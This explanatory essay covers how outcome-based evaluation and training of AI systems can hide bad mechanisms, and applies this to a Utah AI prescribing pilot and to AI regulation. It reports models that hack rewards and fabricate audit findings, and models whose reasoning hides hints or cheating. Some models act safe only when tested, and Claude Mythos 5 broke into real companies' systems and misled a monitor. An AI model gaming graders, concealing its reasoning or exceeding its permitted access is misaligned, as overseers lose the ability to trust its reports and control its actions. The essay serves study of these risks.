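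Training changes the model's internal numbers θ in proportion to Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇log p(yᵢ), where rᵢ is the reward for solution yᵢ, r̄ is the average reward, and ∇log p(yᵢ) is the direction of change in θ that would make that solution more likely.

The formula has no term for whether the steps were sound. Suppose one of the two right solutions doubles a number by mistake and later halves it by mistake. It still gets +0.75, and both mistakes become more likely. Most mistakes spoil the answer, so over thousands of problems the training favours good reasoning. But a bad habit can survive if it rarely changes the answer to a training problem.

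Habits unrelated to the answer can spread too. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show that these habits follow the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads through a population. The simplest form of the equation gives the change in a trait's average level as Cov(w, z)/w̄, where z is the trait, w is the reward and w̄ is the average reward. Suppose half of a model's solutions sound very confident, and 60% of those are right, compared with 40% of the hesitant ones. If training makes solutions more common in proportion to their rewards, the confident share rises from 50% to 60%, although nobody rewarded confidence. When the researchers trained language models by a method like the one above, the equation closely predicted how the traits changed.

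### Equal scores from different mechanisms

A training procedure is *underspecified* when the data and the reward leave open which of several mechanisms the model will learn. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) illustrates this with a simple model of an epidemic. At first, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − γ, where β is the rate at which each person infects others and γ is the rate at which people recover. An outbreak with a β of 0.3 a day and a γ of 0.2 grows by about 10% a day, and so does one with a β of 0.15 and a γ of 0.05. The first eventually infects 58% of the population and the second 94%, but somebody who sees only the early growth can't tell which one is under way.

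D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a neural network to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random numbers that training started from. The versions did about equally well on ordinary test photographs, but their results varied much more on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Since nothing else differed in training, chance determined how well each version handled the new camera.

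The mechanism a model learns may, by chance, be a shortcut like those in the X-ray programs. Underspecification also makes it harder to rely on an earlier test, because a developer who retrains a model on the same data may get a different mechanism with the same score.

### An auditor that invented its findings

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, encountered it while training a small Claude model as an auditor, which questioned other AI models to find out whether they had hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded the auditor according to how concerning its findings were. They also tried a pass-or-fail reward on models in which they had planted a bad behaviour. With these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions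 it had not established.

The auditor's mechanism was defective because it would have reported problems in a harmless model. It was also impermissible, because an auditor has a duty not to make up evidence. Rosu and Wang largely fixed the mechanism by changing what they rewarded. In the new training, a judge compared two audits of the same model, and half of the training used models with nothing planted in them, where the right result was to find nothing. The retrained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it rarely raised false alarms.

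Rosu and Wang could see the problem because they knew what they had planted. Developers usually lack that knowledge, and the score may not reveal the problem. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four test environments in which models learned tricks such as overstating their confidence or altering a score field they could access. In some cases, the ordinary performance score stayed the same or improved while the trick became more common.

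### Rewarding the steps

Developers can also reward the steps, which is called *process supervision*. Rewarding only the final answer is called *outcome supervision*. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two using school mathematics problems. One version of the model was given five worked examples and then trained on whichever of its own solutions reached the right answer. Another learned to imitate thousands of solutions written by people. The researchers also trained separate models, called judges, to score solutions and help choose the best of 96.

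| Training | Judge | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | None | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | None | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome only | Trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions, then outcome | Trained on outcomes | 14.2% | 3.7% |

With a judge, the two basic methods were within two percentage points of each other on final answers, but the outcome-only model used faulty reasoning nearly three times as often when it got the answer right. A school that compared only the answers would have had little reason to prefer either model, although the outcome-only one would have been a considerably worse teacher.

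The size of the difference is uncertain. Two people checked the reasoning in 200 correct solutions from each model, and they often disagreed. The rates with a judge fall to 2.1% and 0.6% if a fault counts only when both people saw it, and rise to 22.8% and 8.3% if it counts when either did.

The last row also shows that when a model had first learned from human solutions, its reasoning was faulty no more often after outcome training than before. This complicates the usual summary that outcome rewards teach bad reasoning. Current models learn from enormous amounts of human writing before they get any rewards, but then go through far more reward training than Uesato and colleagues used, so it is hard to say which row they resemble.

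Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) found a clearer advantage for process supervision on harder problems. People marked 800,000 steps as right, wrong or neutral, and a judge model learned to predict their marks. It scored a solution by multiplying the chances that each step was right, so a ten-step solution with a 98% chance at every step would score 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. When it chose among as many as 1,860 solutions to each problem, it picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a judge trained only on final answers. On recent exam questions that neither judge could have seen, the figures were 72.9% and 63.8%.

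That experiment tested judges and did not retrain the model that wrote the solutions. Lightman and colleagues also graded the chosen solutions by their final answers, so the results don't show how often a right answer came from bad reasoning. A smaller experiment suggests why step labels helped. A new judge learned more when a strong judge labelled whole solutions as good or bad than when the labels came from automatic answer checks, because the strong judge could reject solutions that were right by luck.

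Developers have nevertheless mostly gone back to rewarding outcomes wherever a program can check them. One obstacle to rewarding steps is that human step labels are reliable but expensive to collect, according to *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The Chinese company DeepSeek tried step judges while developing R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, but gave them up because steps were hard to define and grade, and a model could learn to exploit the judge. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns that models trained directly on a step judge's scores can learn to exploit it. Step judges also tend to fail on mathematics harder than the problems they were trained on, according to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025).

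More recently, researchers have tried to keep the benefits of checking steps without using human labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with a program that tests each step against a fixed rule, much as a proof checker does. *Inducing Process Supervision* rewards a model only for predicting whether a whole solution is right. The model still gets better at spotting faulty steps, because finding one helps it predict a wrong answer. Both approaches work best where steps are clearly right or wrong, which is seldom true of medical advice or business plans.

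### What the written reasoning leaves out

Recent models write out their reasoning, often at length, before they answer. If this text fully described how they reached the answer, a person could check the mechanism by reading it.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, or what looked like an answer key hidden in the file. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and R1's in 39%. The researchers also trained a model in six environments, each with a planted reward hack. The model used the hacks more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six environments its reasoning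 mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Planted hints are artificial, and the omissions are less common with ordinary questions. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, also in 2025, asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X was bigger than Y and whether Y was bigger than X. Sometimes a model said yes to both and gave plausible reasons each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Both studies tested models that are now old, so their exact rates are a poor guide to current models.

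The hint experiments included more than one kind of wrong mechanism. Following a professor's opinion is defective if the professor is sometimes wrong. Using an answer key that the model has no right to see is impermissible, even if every answer in it is correct. When the written reasoning mentions neither, a reader can't tell whether the model followed the opinion, used the key, or solved the problem itself.

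Rewarding honest-looking reasoning may not stop a model from cheating. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried something close to this by penalising a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. After enough training, the model still cheated but its reasoning no longer mentioned it, because the penalty applied to the written reasoning rather than to the cheating itself. Process rewards have this weakness whenever people can see only part of the process that produces the answer.

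### Siding with the grader

A model that reasons about its own training can hack a reward deliberately, which a simpler program can't. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what would earn a high reward and acts on that. A program that learned to steer a racing boat in circles to collect points was hacking its reward without any concept of reward. A reward-seeking model can also behave well, for example when it decides not to cheat on a coding test because a grader would probably notice.

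Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to detect this. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its reward training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty while the leaders preferred finishing the task. The researchers gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

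| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version could look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it had learned about its grader. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences, even on trivial matters such as which quotation marks to use, while their response to other authorities changed relatively little. This mechanism is defective because it produces good conduct only while the grader rewards it, and breaking the promise was also wrong.

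OpenAI had not given these versions any safety training, so they were not the o3 that the public used. The effect also may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after its reward training, but did not find it. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways to say why. What a model learns to do for its reward seems to matter. When Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the openly available gpt-oss-120b that had trained on cheating, the gap between its two copies averaged 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

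Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, appeared on 3 December 2026 and gives a mathematical account of why such traits spread. It breaks the change in a trait down into the separate training pressures that make the trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

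As a rough illustration, suppose a model goes through 1,000 rounds of training. If every round uses the same kind of task, a trick that works only on that task can earn a reward 1,000 times. If the rounds are split evenly among 100 kinds of task, each such trick can earn a reward only 10 times, but reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader wants, can still earn one 1,000 times. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very rare.

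More varied training is the usual remedy for a shortcut. An X-ray program that learns from many hospitals is less likely to rely on one hospital's equipment. This doesn't discourage reward-seeking in the same way, because every kind of task has a grader. Varied training should also favour doing what the developers intended, since that works on every task too. But the two strategies earn the same reward when the grader is accurate, and reward-seeking earns more when the grader makes mistakes.

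Developers can also use outcome training to encourage good conduct. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk in realistic situations, and the models improved on most of more than 50 outside benchmarks. This is good evidence that the training can carry over to new subjects, but weaker evidence about what the models learned, because a benchmark is also a kind of grader and a capable reward-seeking model would do well on it.

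### The simulation that was the real internet

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems. The models were taking part in security exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but they did, because somebody had misconfigured the exercises.

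The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5. It had read that a user in the exercise would install a certain software package. No package with that name existed yet on PyPI, the public site that supplies most software for the Python programming language, so the model created a malicious one and uploaded it to the real site. Fifteen outside systems installed it, apparently all belonging to security companies that scan new software. One of them leaked its passwords, which the model used to enter the company's live database.

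Throughout, the model's written reasoning described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic's first report, in July, largely took this at face value. The September assessment says the company should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the model's beliefs from what it wrote.

Several experiments changed Anthropic's view. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs from the incident, one at a time and without the history. The copies classified 79% of them as signs of a real system. The model's reasoning during the incident had clearly included that conclusion about 1% of the time.

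The researchers also went back to the point where the model was about to commit to the upload and added evidence that its surroundings were real. The model then considered in its reasoning that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went outside the exercise just as often as before, in about 45% of runs. Only a flat statement that a host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

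The reasoning that discounted this evidence was faulty, and breaking into the companies' systems was impermissible. Neither required an alien way of thinking, since a person who badly wants to finish a job may also find reasons why the rules don't apply. Most people, though, would have stopped well before looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, as Mythos 5 did. The written reasoning also misled software meant to catch such behaviour. One monitor, run on the incident afterwards, accepted the claim that the environment was a simulation and raised no alarm.

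The incident does not clearly show that outcome training caused the problem. Anthropic looked for a root cause in the training but found none. Biased reasoning appeared in some reward training but did not become more common as the training went on, and adding more training aimed at good conduct reduced it. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time, so even the 30% figure is hard to interpret.

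### Systems that can respond to a test

The second premise of the equal-results argument, that future cases will resemble the test cases, was already doubtful for X-ray programs. But an X-ray program gives the same answer to the same image whether a researcher or a doctor submits it, and a scorecard adds up points the same way for real and invented applicants. A language model takes in far more context, which often includes signs that somebody is testing it.

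In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test, partly from how the steering wheel moved, and to cut pollution only then. More laboratory tests would not have revealed this. Volkswagen's engineers did it deliberately, but a model trained on outcomes could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports models that learned to appear safe only in situations that looked like tests.

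Højmark and colleagues met the same problem. When they told a model what its grader preferred, it sometimes treated the statement as a trap and chose the answer it thought the testers were looking for, so they taught the preferences through documents instead. Hiding the signs of a test helps, but the tester has to think of every sign the model might use. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model made the opposite mistake. Its surroundings were real, but it reasoned as though they were a test. A model that takes more risks in a simulation is therefore dangerous whenever real work looks like a simulation.

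A system that acts also creates many of the cases it later faces. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in its exercise, and each one added to the history that shaped the next. When the researchers reminded it, just before its next action, which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped 90% of the time. When they gave the reminder three turns earlier, it stopped only 40% of the time. A developer who tested single decisions would have seen a rate close to 90%, but a company that left the model to work overnight would have needed to know about the 40% rate.

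### Aren't people selected by results too?

Schools and employers also reward people for results, and hospitals let surgeons operate without examining how their brains reach decisions. People are not good at explaining themselves either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pair on the far right was the choice of 40% of the shoppers, and the pair on the far left the choice of 12%. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by working out a plausible reason, much as an onlooker would.

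People also behave differently when they are watched or tested. Drivers slow down for speed cameras, and some teachers prepare pupils for the exam at the expense of the subject. A standard that disqualified an AI for explaining itself incompletely and behaving better when observed would also disqualify most human workers.

This is a fair reply to anyone who demands that a model explain itself perfectly. It is less convincing as a case for treating models and people alike, because human failures are more varied and better known. Suppose two reviewers each miss one dangerous order in 100. If they are people who miss different things for different reasons, about one dangerous order in 10,000 will get past both. If they are copies of the same model, they may miss nearly the same orders, so the second adds little. Human reviewers aren't fully independent, since they may have the same training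 or fear the same boss. But a company can hire people with different backgrounds more easily than it can find out whether two models share a weakness.

Institutions also have long experience of how people go wrong. Banks make staff take holidays because fraud often comes to light when somebody else does the work, and airlines limit pilots' hours because tired people make mistakes. Nobody yet has comparable knowledge of how language models go wrong, and it would need revising with each new version. Anthropic's testing before release had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real.

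Researchers can change one fact and watch the same model choose again, which they could never do with a person. Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of a model opposite ideas about their grader, and Anthropic reran a single moment in the Mythos 5 incident with different evidence. Nisbett and Wilson, by contrast, had to infer what influenced their shoppers by comparing one group with another. Rerunning a model with one fact changed is a better way to find out what drives it than asking it to explain.

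## What to ask before giving such systems high-stakes roles

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from the startup Doctronic renew prescriptions. The pilot covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Doctors check every renewal at first and fewer as the pilot goes on. A state that licenses an AI this way needs evidence for each premise of the equal-results argument, and that evidence must be about the role the AI will actually have.

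### Who chose the measure

Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026), a headline figure the company chose itself. The figure doesn't measure how serious the other 1% of cases were, and it measures accuracy only if the physicians were right. High agreement is also easy to achieve when most decisions are the same. Suppose doctors renew 97 of every 100 prescriptions and refuse three because the patient needs a blood test first or has started a drug that interacts with the old one. A program that renews everything will match the doctors' decisions 97% of the time and make all three dangerous mistakes.

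Utah will judge the Doctronic pilot on more than agreement. The Washington Examiner's *Utah allows AI to renew medical prescriptions* lists timely refills, whether patients keep taking their medicine, access, satisfaction, safety, efficiency and cost. But a system that approved requests too readily could improve most of these measures. Safety is the main exception and the hardest to measure, because a patient harmed by a drug may turn up months later at a different clinic. Before a pilot starts, somebody other than the company should decide which errors count as serious, and later check patients' records for them. Without that check, the evidence for the first premise is weak even when the score is high.

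### Asking the same question twice

A pilot on real patients in Utah is good evidence that the system works for patients there. It avoids the problem of the X-ray programs that worked only at the hospitals that supplied their training images. But patients may change their behaviour once they learn how the system works. Someone who is refused a drug could start again and give different answers, much as a loan applicant could have left the income question blank on Fair Isaac's scorecard. Testers can look for this weakness by submitting a case repeatedly and changing one detail each time.

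Repeating each case also shows whether a right answer was luck. Suppose two models each get 97 of 100 test cases right on a single try. The first always fails the same three cases and always gets the other 97 right. The second has a 3% chance of failing any case on any try, so it will get only about 86 of the 100 right five times in a row (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86).

A hospital that tried each case once would see both models pass 97% of them, and would wrongly conclude that the second could handle any case it had passed. The hospital can keep the first model away from the kinds of case it fails, but it can't tell in advance when the second will go wrong.

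Testers can repeat questions with little effort, so this part of the evidence could improve quickly. It is harder to test a model that may notice the test, and a reward-seeking model that notices has a reason to behave well. For language models, the evidence for the second premise is therefore moderate where testers have used local cases and varied them, and weak where it comes only from a public benchmark.

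### What 500 clean prescriptions show

The checks on Doctronic's system loosen in stages. Physicians review its output in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000, according to Stanford Health Policy. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that reviewers later check a random sample of about 10% of prescriptions.

Suppose a physician reviews 500 of the prescriptions and finds no serious errors. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 500, or 0.6%. If the system wrote 100,000 prescriptions, 600 of them could contain a serious error. With one serious error in the 500, the upper limit would be about 0.95%. To support a rate of one in 10,000, the physician would have to review about 30,000 prescriptions without finding a serious error.

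The calculation also assumes that the physician notices every error. If she notices four in five, a clean record rules out only error rates above 0.75%. She may notice fewer when the AI's answer is already on the screen. Some radiologists seem to have been more likely to miss a cancer when the mammography software had left it unmarked.

The first stage mainly protects patients, since the physician can stop a bad prescription before anyone uses it. Its 250 cases should also expose gross faults. If the system makes a serious error in one case in 50, the chance of at least one such error in 250 cases is over 99%. In the second stage, the system acts before the physician looks, so its mistakes can reach patients.

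The random sample can show whether performance has worsened, but it may do so slowly. Suppose the system writes 200 prescriptions a week, the physician checks 20 of them, and the rate of serious errors rises to 2%. She has about a one-in-three chance of seeing an error in the first week and about a four-in-five chance within four weeks. She should check more after every software update, because the prescriptions she reviewed earlier came from a different version.

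None of the stages can show whether the AI prescribes better or worse than a doctor, because they all judge the AI by the reviewing doctor's decision. Utah could get a fair comparison cheaply by mixing in prescriptions written by other doctors and not telling the reviewer who wrote which. The state would also need to decide in advance how many errors would stop the pilot from moving to its next stage.

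Whether a limit of 0.6% is good enough depends on what an error could do. It might be acceptable for a drug whose side effects are mild and reversible, but the pilot includes drugs for diabetes and depression, where an error could do serious harm. Finding no errors among all 1,250 patients in the first two stages would lower the limit to 0.24%.

But that figure combines very different drugs. According to Dinsmore, the first stage covers 250 renewals of each class of drug. For any one class, 250 clean renewals put the limit at 1.2%. Anyone who uses the lower figure for antidepressants assumes that the system's record with blood pressure pills also applies to antidepressants.

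### A thousand copies of one prescriber

Pooling results from many clinics is a less effective way for a company to reach 30,000 cases than it seems, because every clinic would be using a copy of the same model. If the model has never learned that two drugs interact, it will miss the interaction at every clinic where a patient takes both.

Suppose 100 clinics review 10,000 prescriptions without finding a serious error. If the cases were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the error rate at 0.03%. Now suppose that errors depend entirely on the kind of patient, and that the prescriptions cover 200 equally common kinds. The clinics have then run only 200 independent trials, and the limit is 1.5%. Adding another 100 clinics with the same kinds of patient would not lower it. Real models fall between these two cases, because some of their errors vary randomly from one try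 to the next.

Shared faults also change how bad the worst case can be. Imagine 1,000 doctors who each have a 1% chance of holding the same dangerous belief about a drug. If they formed their beliefs independently, about ten of them will hold it, and a colleague or pharmacist may notice that their prescriptions are unusual. If copies of one model replace all 1,000, there is a 99% chance that none has the fault and a 1% chance that all of them do. The average harm is the same, but in the bad case no prescription looks unusual. (There is also an advantage, because once somebody finds the fault, the company can correct every copy at once.)

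Using a second company's model as a check helps only if the two models fail on different cases. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, reports how often models fail the same questions. Those rates will be higher than in ordinary work because the test leaves out questions that were too easy for the models used for screening. A hospital that wants two models to check each other should run both on its own past cases and count how often they make the same mistake.

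For common tasks, a staged pilot can therefore provide decent evidence for the third premise, down to error rates of perhaps one in several hundred. It provides much weaker evidence for roles where one failure in 100,000 would be too many.

### Who can object

If Doctronic's system refuses to renew a prescription, the patient loses time and perhaps money, but she can still see a doctor, who may decide differently. A wrong approval is more dangerous, and a right to contest decisions doesn't help, because a patient who got what she asked for has no reason to appeal. In medicine the state therefore has to look for wrong approvals itself. A right to contest is more useful for loans, jobs and benefits, because the people who lose out usually know it and may have information that the system lacked.

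Doctors in Utah also objected to how the state had approved the pilot. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can adjust how a rule applies to one product for a limited, supervised period, but only if the agency that regulates the field agrees. In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards. It strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied by defending the safeguards and said it looked forward to involving the Board more.

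Hooper Lundy notes that the incidents reported in the pilot ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". This is a reasonable, if early, answer to concerns about safety, but it doesn't address the complaint about late consultation. That complaint was about whether the process was legitimate, and it would stand even if the system had made no errors.

To settle the fourth premise, an institution has to ask what it owes the people affected. If it owes them a hearing or a reason, it should confirm that its staff can provide one before it buys a system.

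### Can inspecting the model fill the gap?

Because testing leaves so much open, another question is whether someone could look inside the model instead. A full account of the mechanism would help most with the second premise, because it would show which cues the model relies on, and so which changes would make it fail. It would also help with rare failures, as a proof does, because someone who understood every rule would not have to wait for each one to go wrong.

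Nobody has such an account of a large language model. Researchers have partial tools, such as one Anthropic built by training Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. On its research page, Anthropic claims only that such tools make unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning easier to detect.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, describes turning to practical safety tasks that researchers can test on today's models. One of his examples is Anthropic's work on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers found internal activity linked to the model's recognising that it was being tested. When they suppressed this activity, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so its good results had depended partly on recognising the test. This bears on the second premise, and researchers could not have learned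 it from the results alone.

A monitor that reads a model's internal activity still makes errors. Suppose 600 of 100,000 prescriptions contain a serious error, and a monitor catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the sound ones. It would catch 540 errors and miss 60, and doctors would have to recheck 994 sound prescriptions. Most clinics would be glad to have such a monitor. But researchers can measure the 90% only on errors they know about, often ones they planted, and the monitor may do worse on others. It may catch an error when the model represents a drug interaction internally but prescribes the drugs anyway. If the model never learned about the interaction, its internal activity may look normal.

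Interpretability is therefore useful today for finding faults, and a buyer who sees a finding like the one about Sonnet 4.5 should ask for different tests. A clean result is much weaker evidence, and buyers should not use it to reduce the number of cases that people review until researchers have shown how often the interpretability tool misses faults they did not plant.

### What the law asks for

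The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems, including ones that score people's credit, screen job applicants or assist judges. Providers must manage risks, use suitable and representative data, keep technical documents and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it, all of which is process assurance. They must also achieve and state an appropriate level of accuracy, monitor the system in use and report serious incidents, which produces outcome evidence. The Act sets no general accuracy figure, and for most stand-alone systems the provider judges its own compliance.

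None of the main high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start for stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted technical standards and guidelines to be available first.

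When a decision based on a high-risk system significantly harms someone, Article 86 of the Act also gives them a right to an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. This right can cover decisions in which a person plays a real part, which the GDPR's article on automated decisions mostly leaves out. It is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the delayed sections to define which systems are high-risk.

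Colorado has moved away from process assurance. Its 2024 law would have required risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reasonable care, but the state never put it into effect and replaced it in May 2026. According to Davis Polk, the new law drops all three requirements and focuses on what companies must tell people. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers decisions in areas such as loans, housing, jobs, insurance and health care. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on 2 December that the state had adopted the detailed rules, which set out when a company can decline a request for human review.

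The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, would require a company to give the main reasons for an adverse decision within 30 days. If a score was among those reasons, the company would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. A company that could not explain how its system had influenced the decision would be breaking the law. The CFPB took a similar position on complex credit models but withdrew it in 2025.

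The draft's examples of human review are less demanding than they first appear. In one, a landlord refuses to renew a lease because of past violations, although an investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them. The reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence. In another, a shop refuses a customer a store card. The reviewer confirms that the system worked as intended and that her credit score was below the cut-off. The review can end there, without anyone considering whether the system's rules suit her case. She also can't demand a correction to the score, because, as *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out, Colorado lets people correct facts but not scores or predictions.

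California's rules, which take effect the same day, generally require companies to offer either an opt-out from automated decisions or an appeal to a person. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for a system that only assesses whether someone can do a job or a course, provided it works for that purpose and doesn't discriminate unlawfully. For those decisions, California very nearly adopts the equal-results argument by accepting good results in place of a right to contest.

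American bank regulators ask the most direct questions about how a model works, but they no longer insist that banks answer them. In April 2026 they replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends checking whether a model's design makes sense, as well as comparing its predictions with what happened. It also withdraws the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and says that supervisors will not criticize banks for failing to follow the new guidance. In its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve says it expects the new guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

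The guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, but the regulators plan to ask for information about them. For now, a bank has more official advice on checking a traditional credit model than on checking a language model that acts on its own.

The table sorts the duties by the kind of evidence they produce. Colorado's entries follow the law and the August draft.

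| | Outcome evidence | Process assurance | Reasons and review | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Stated accuracy, monitoring in use, incident reports | Risk management, data quality, documents, logs, human oversight | Explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | Main duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Colorado | Developers' instructions for monitoring | Developers' documents on uses, limits and training data | Notice, main reasons, correction of facts, human review | Starts 1 January 2027 |
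| US bank guidance | Comparison of predictions with results | Checks on design, governance | None | In effect, but not enforceable |

None of these rules specifies how many cases a company must test or how often its system may fail. A company could comply with all of them and still have little evidence for the third premise. Utah's pilot requires far less paperwork, but it produces a count of errors.

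### The cost of waiting

Rules like these can delay systems that would help people. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz blames missed medication for over $100 billion a year in avoidable medical costs. A renewal that takes minutes and costs $4 should prevent some of that. The AI in the MASAI trial cut radiologists' screen reading by 44%, and a screening programme goes without that saving while it waits for more evidence.

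Businesses had more practical complaints about Colorado's rules. AFSA (2026), a trade group for consumer lenders, said its members needed considerably more time because the state would finish the rules only weeks before they took effect. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) also objected for the Chamber that the state had not published a cost estimate. Consumer groups, including EPIC, asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

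The Chamber was right that a promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" gives a company little to plan around. Its objection to the human review rules is weaker. Under the October draft, regulators would presume that a system had influenced a decision if a reviewer saw its output and reached the same result. Crenshaw replied that this "penalizes accuracy", because a reviewer may agree with a good system for independent reasons. That can happen, but an outsider can't tell such a reviewer from one who just clicked "accept". A company could show that its reviewers reached their own decisions by having them record those decisions before they see the system's.

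The argument against delay is strongest when good evidence already exists, as it does for Waymo's injury record. It is much weaker for a system with only a few hundred reviewed cases, because nobody yet knows whether its benefits exceed its harms. Oskowitz's $100 billion is the cost of all missed medication, including doses missed by people who forget their pills, can't afford them or dislike the side effects. Faster renewals would not help most of those people.

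Collecting the missing evidence may also take less time than companies fear. Suppose automatic renewal would prevent serious harm to 200 patients in every 100,000 by avoiding gaps in treatment. After 500 clean reviews, the system might still be harming as many as 600 in every 100,000. After 1,500, that upper limit would fall to 200, so the system would probably be doing more good than harm. At five minutes each, the extra 1,000 reviews would take a doctor about 83 hours. Patients could keep getting renewals during the reviews, because the doctor would be checking prescriptions the system was already writing.
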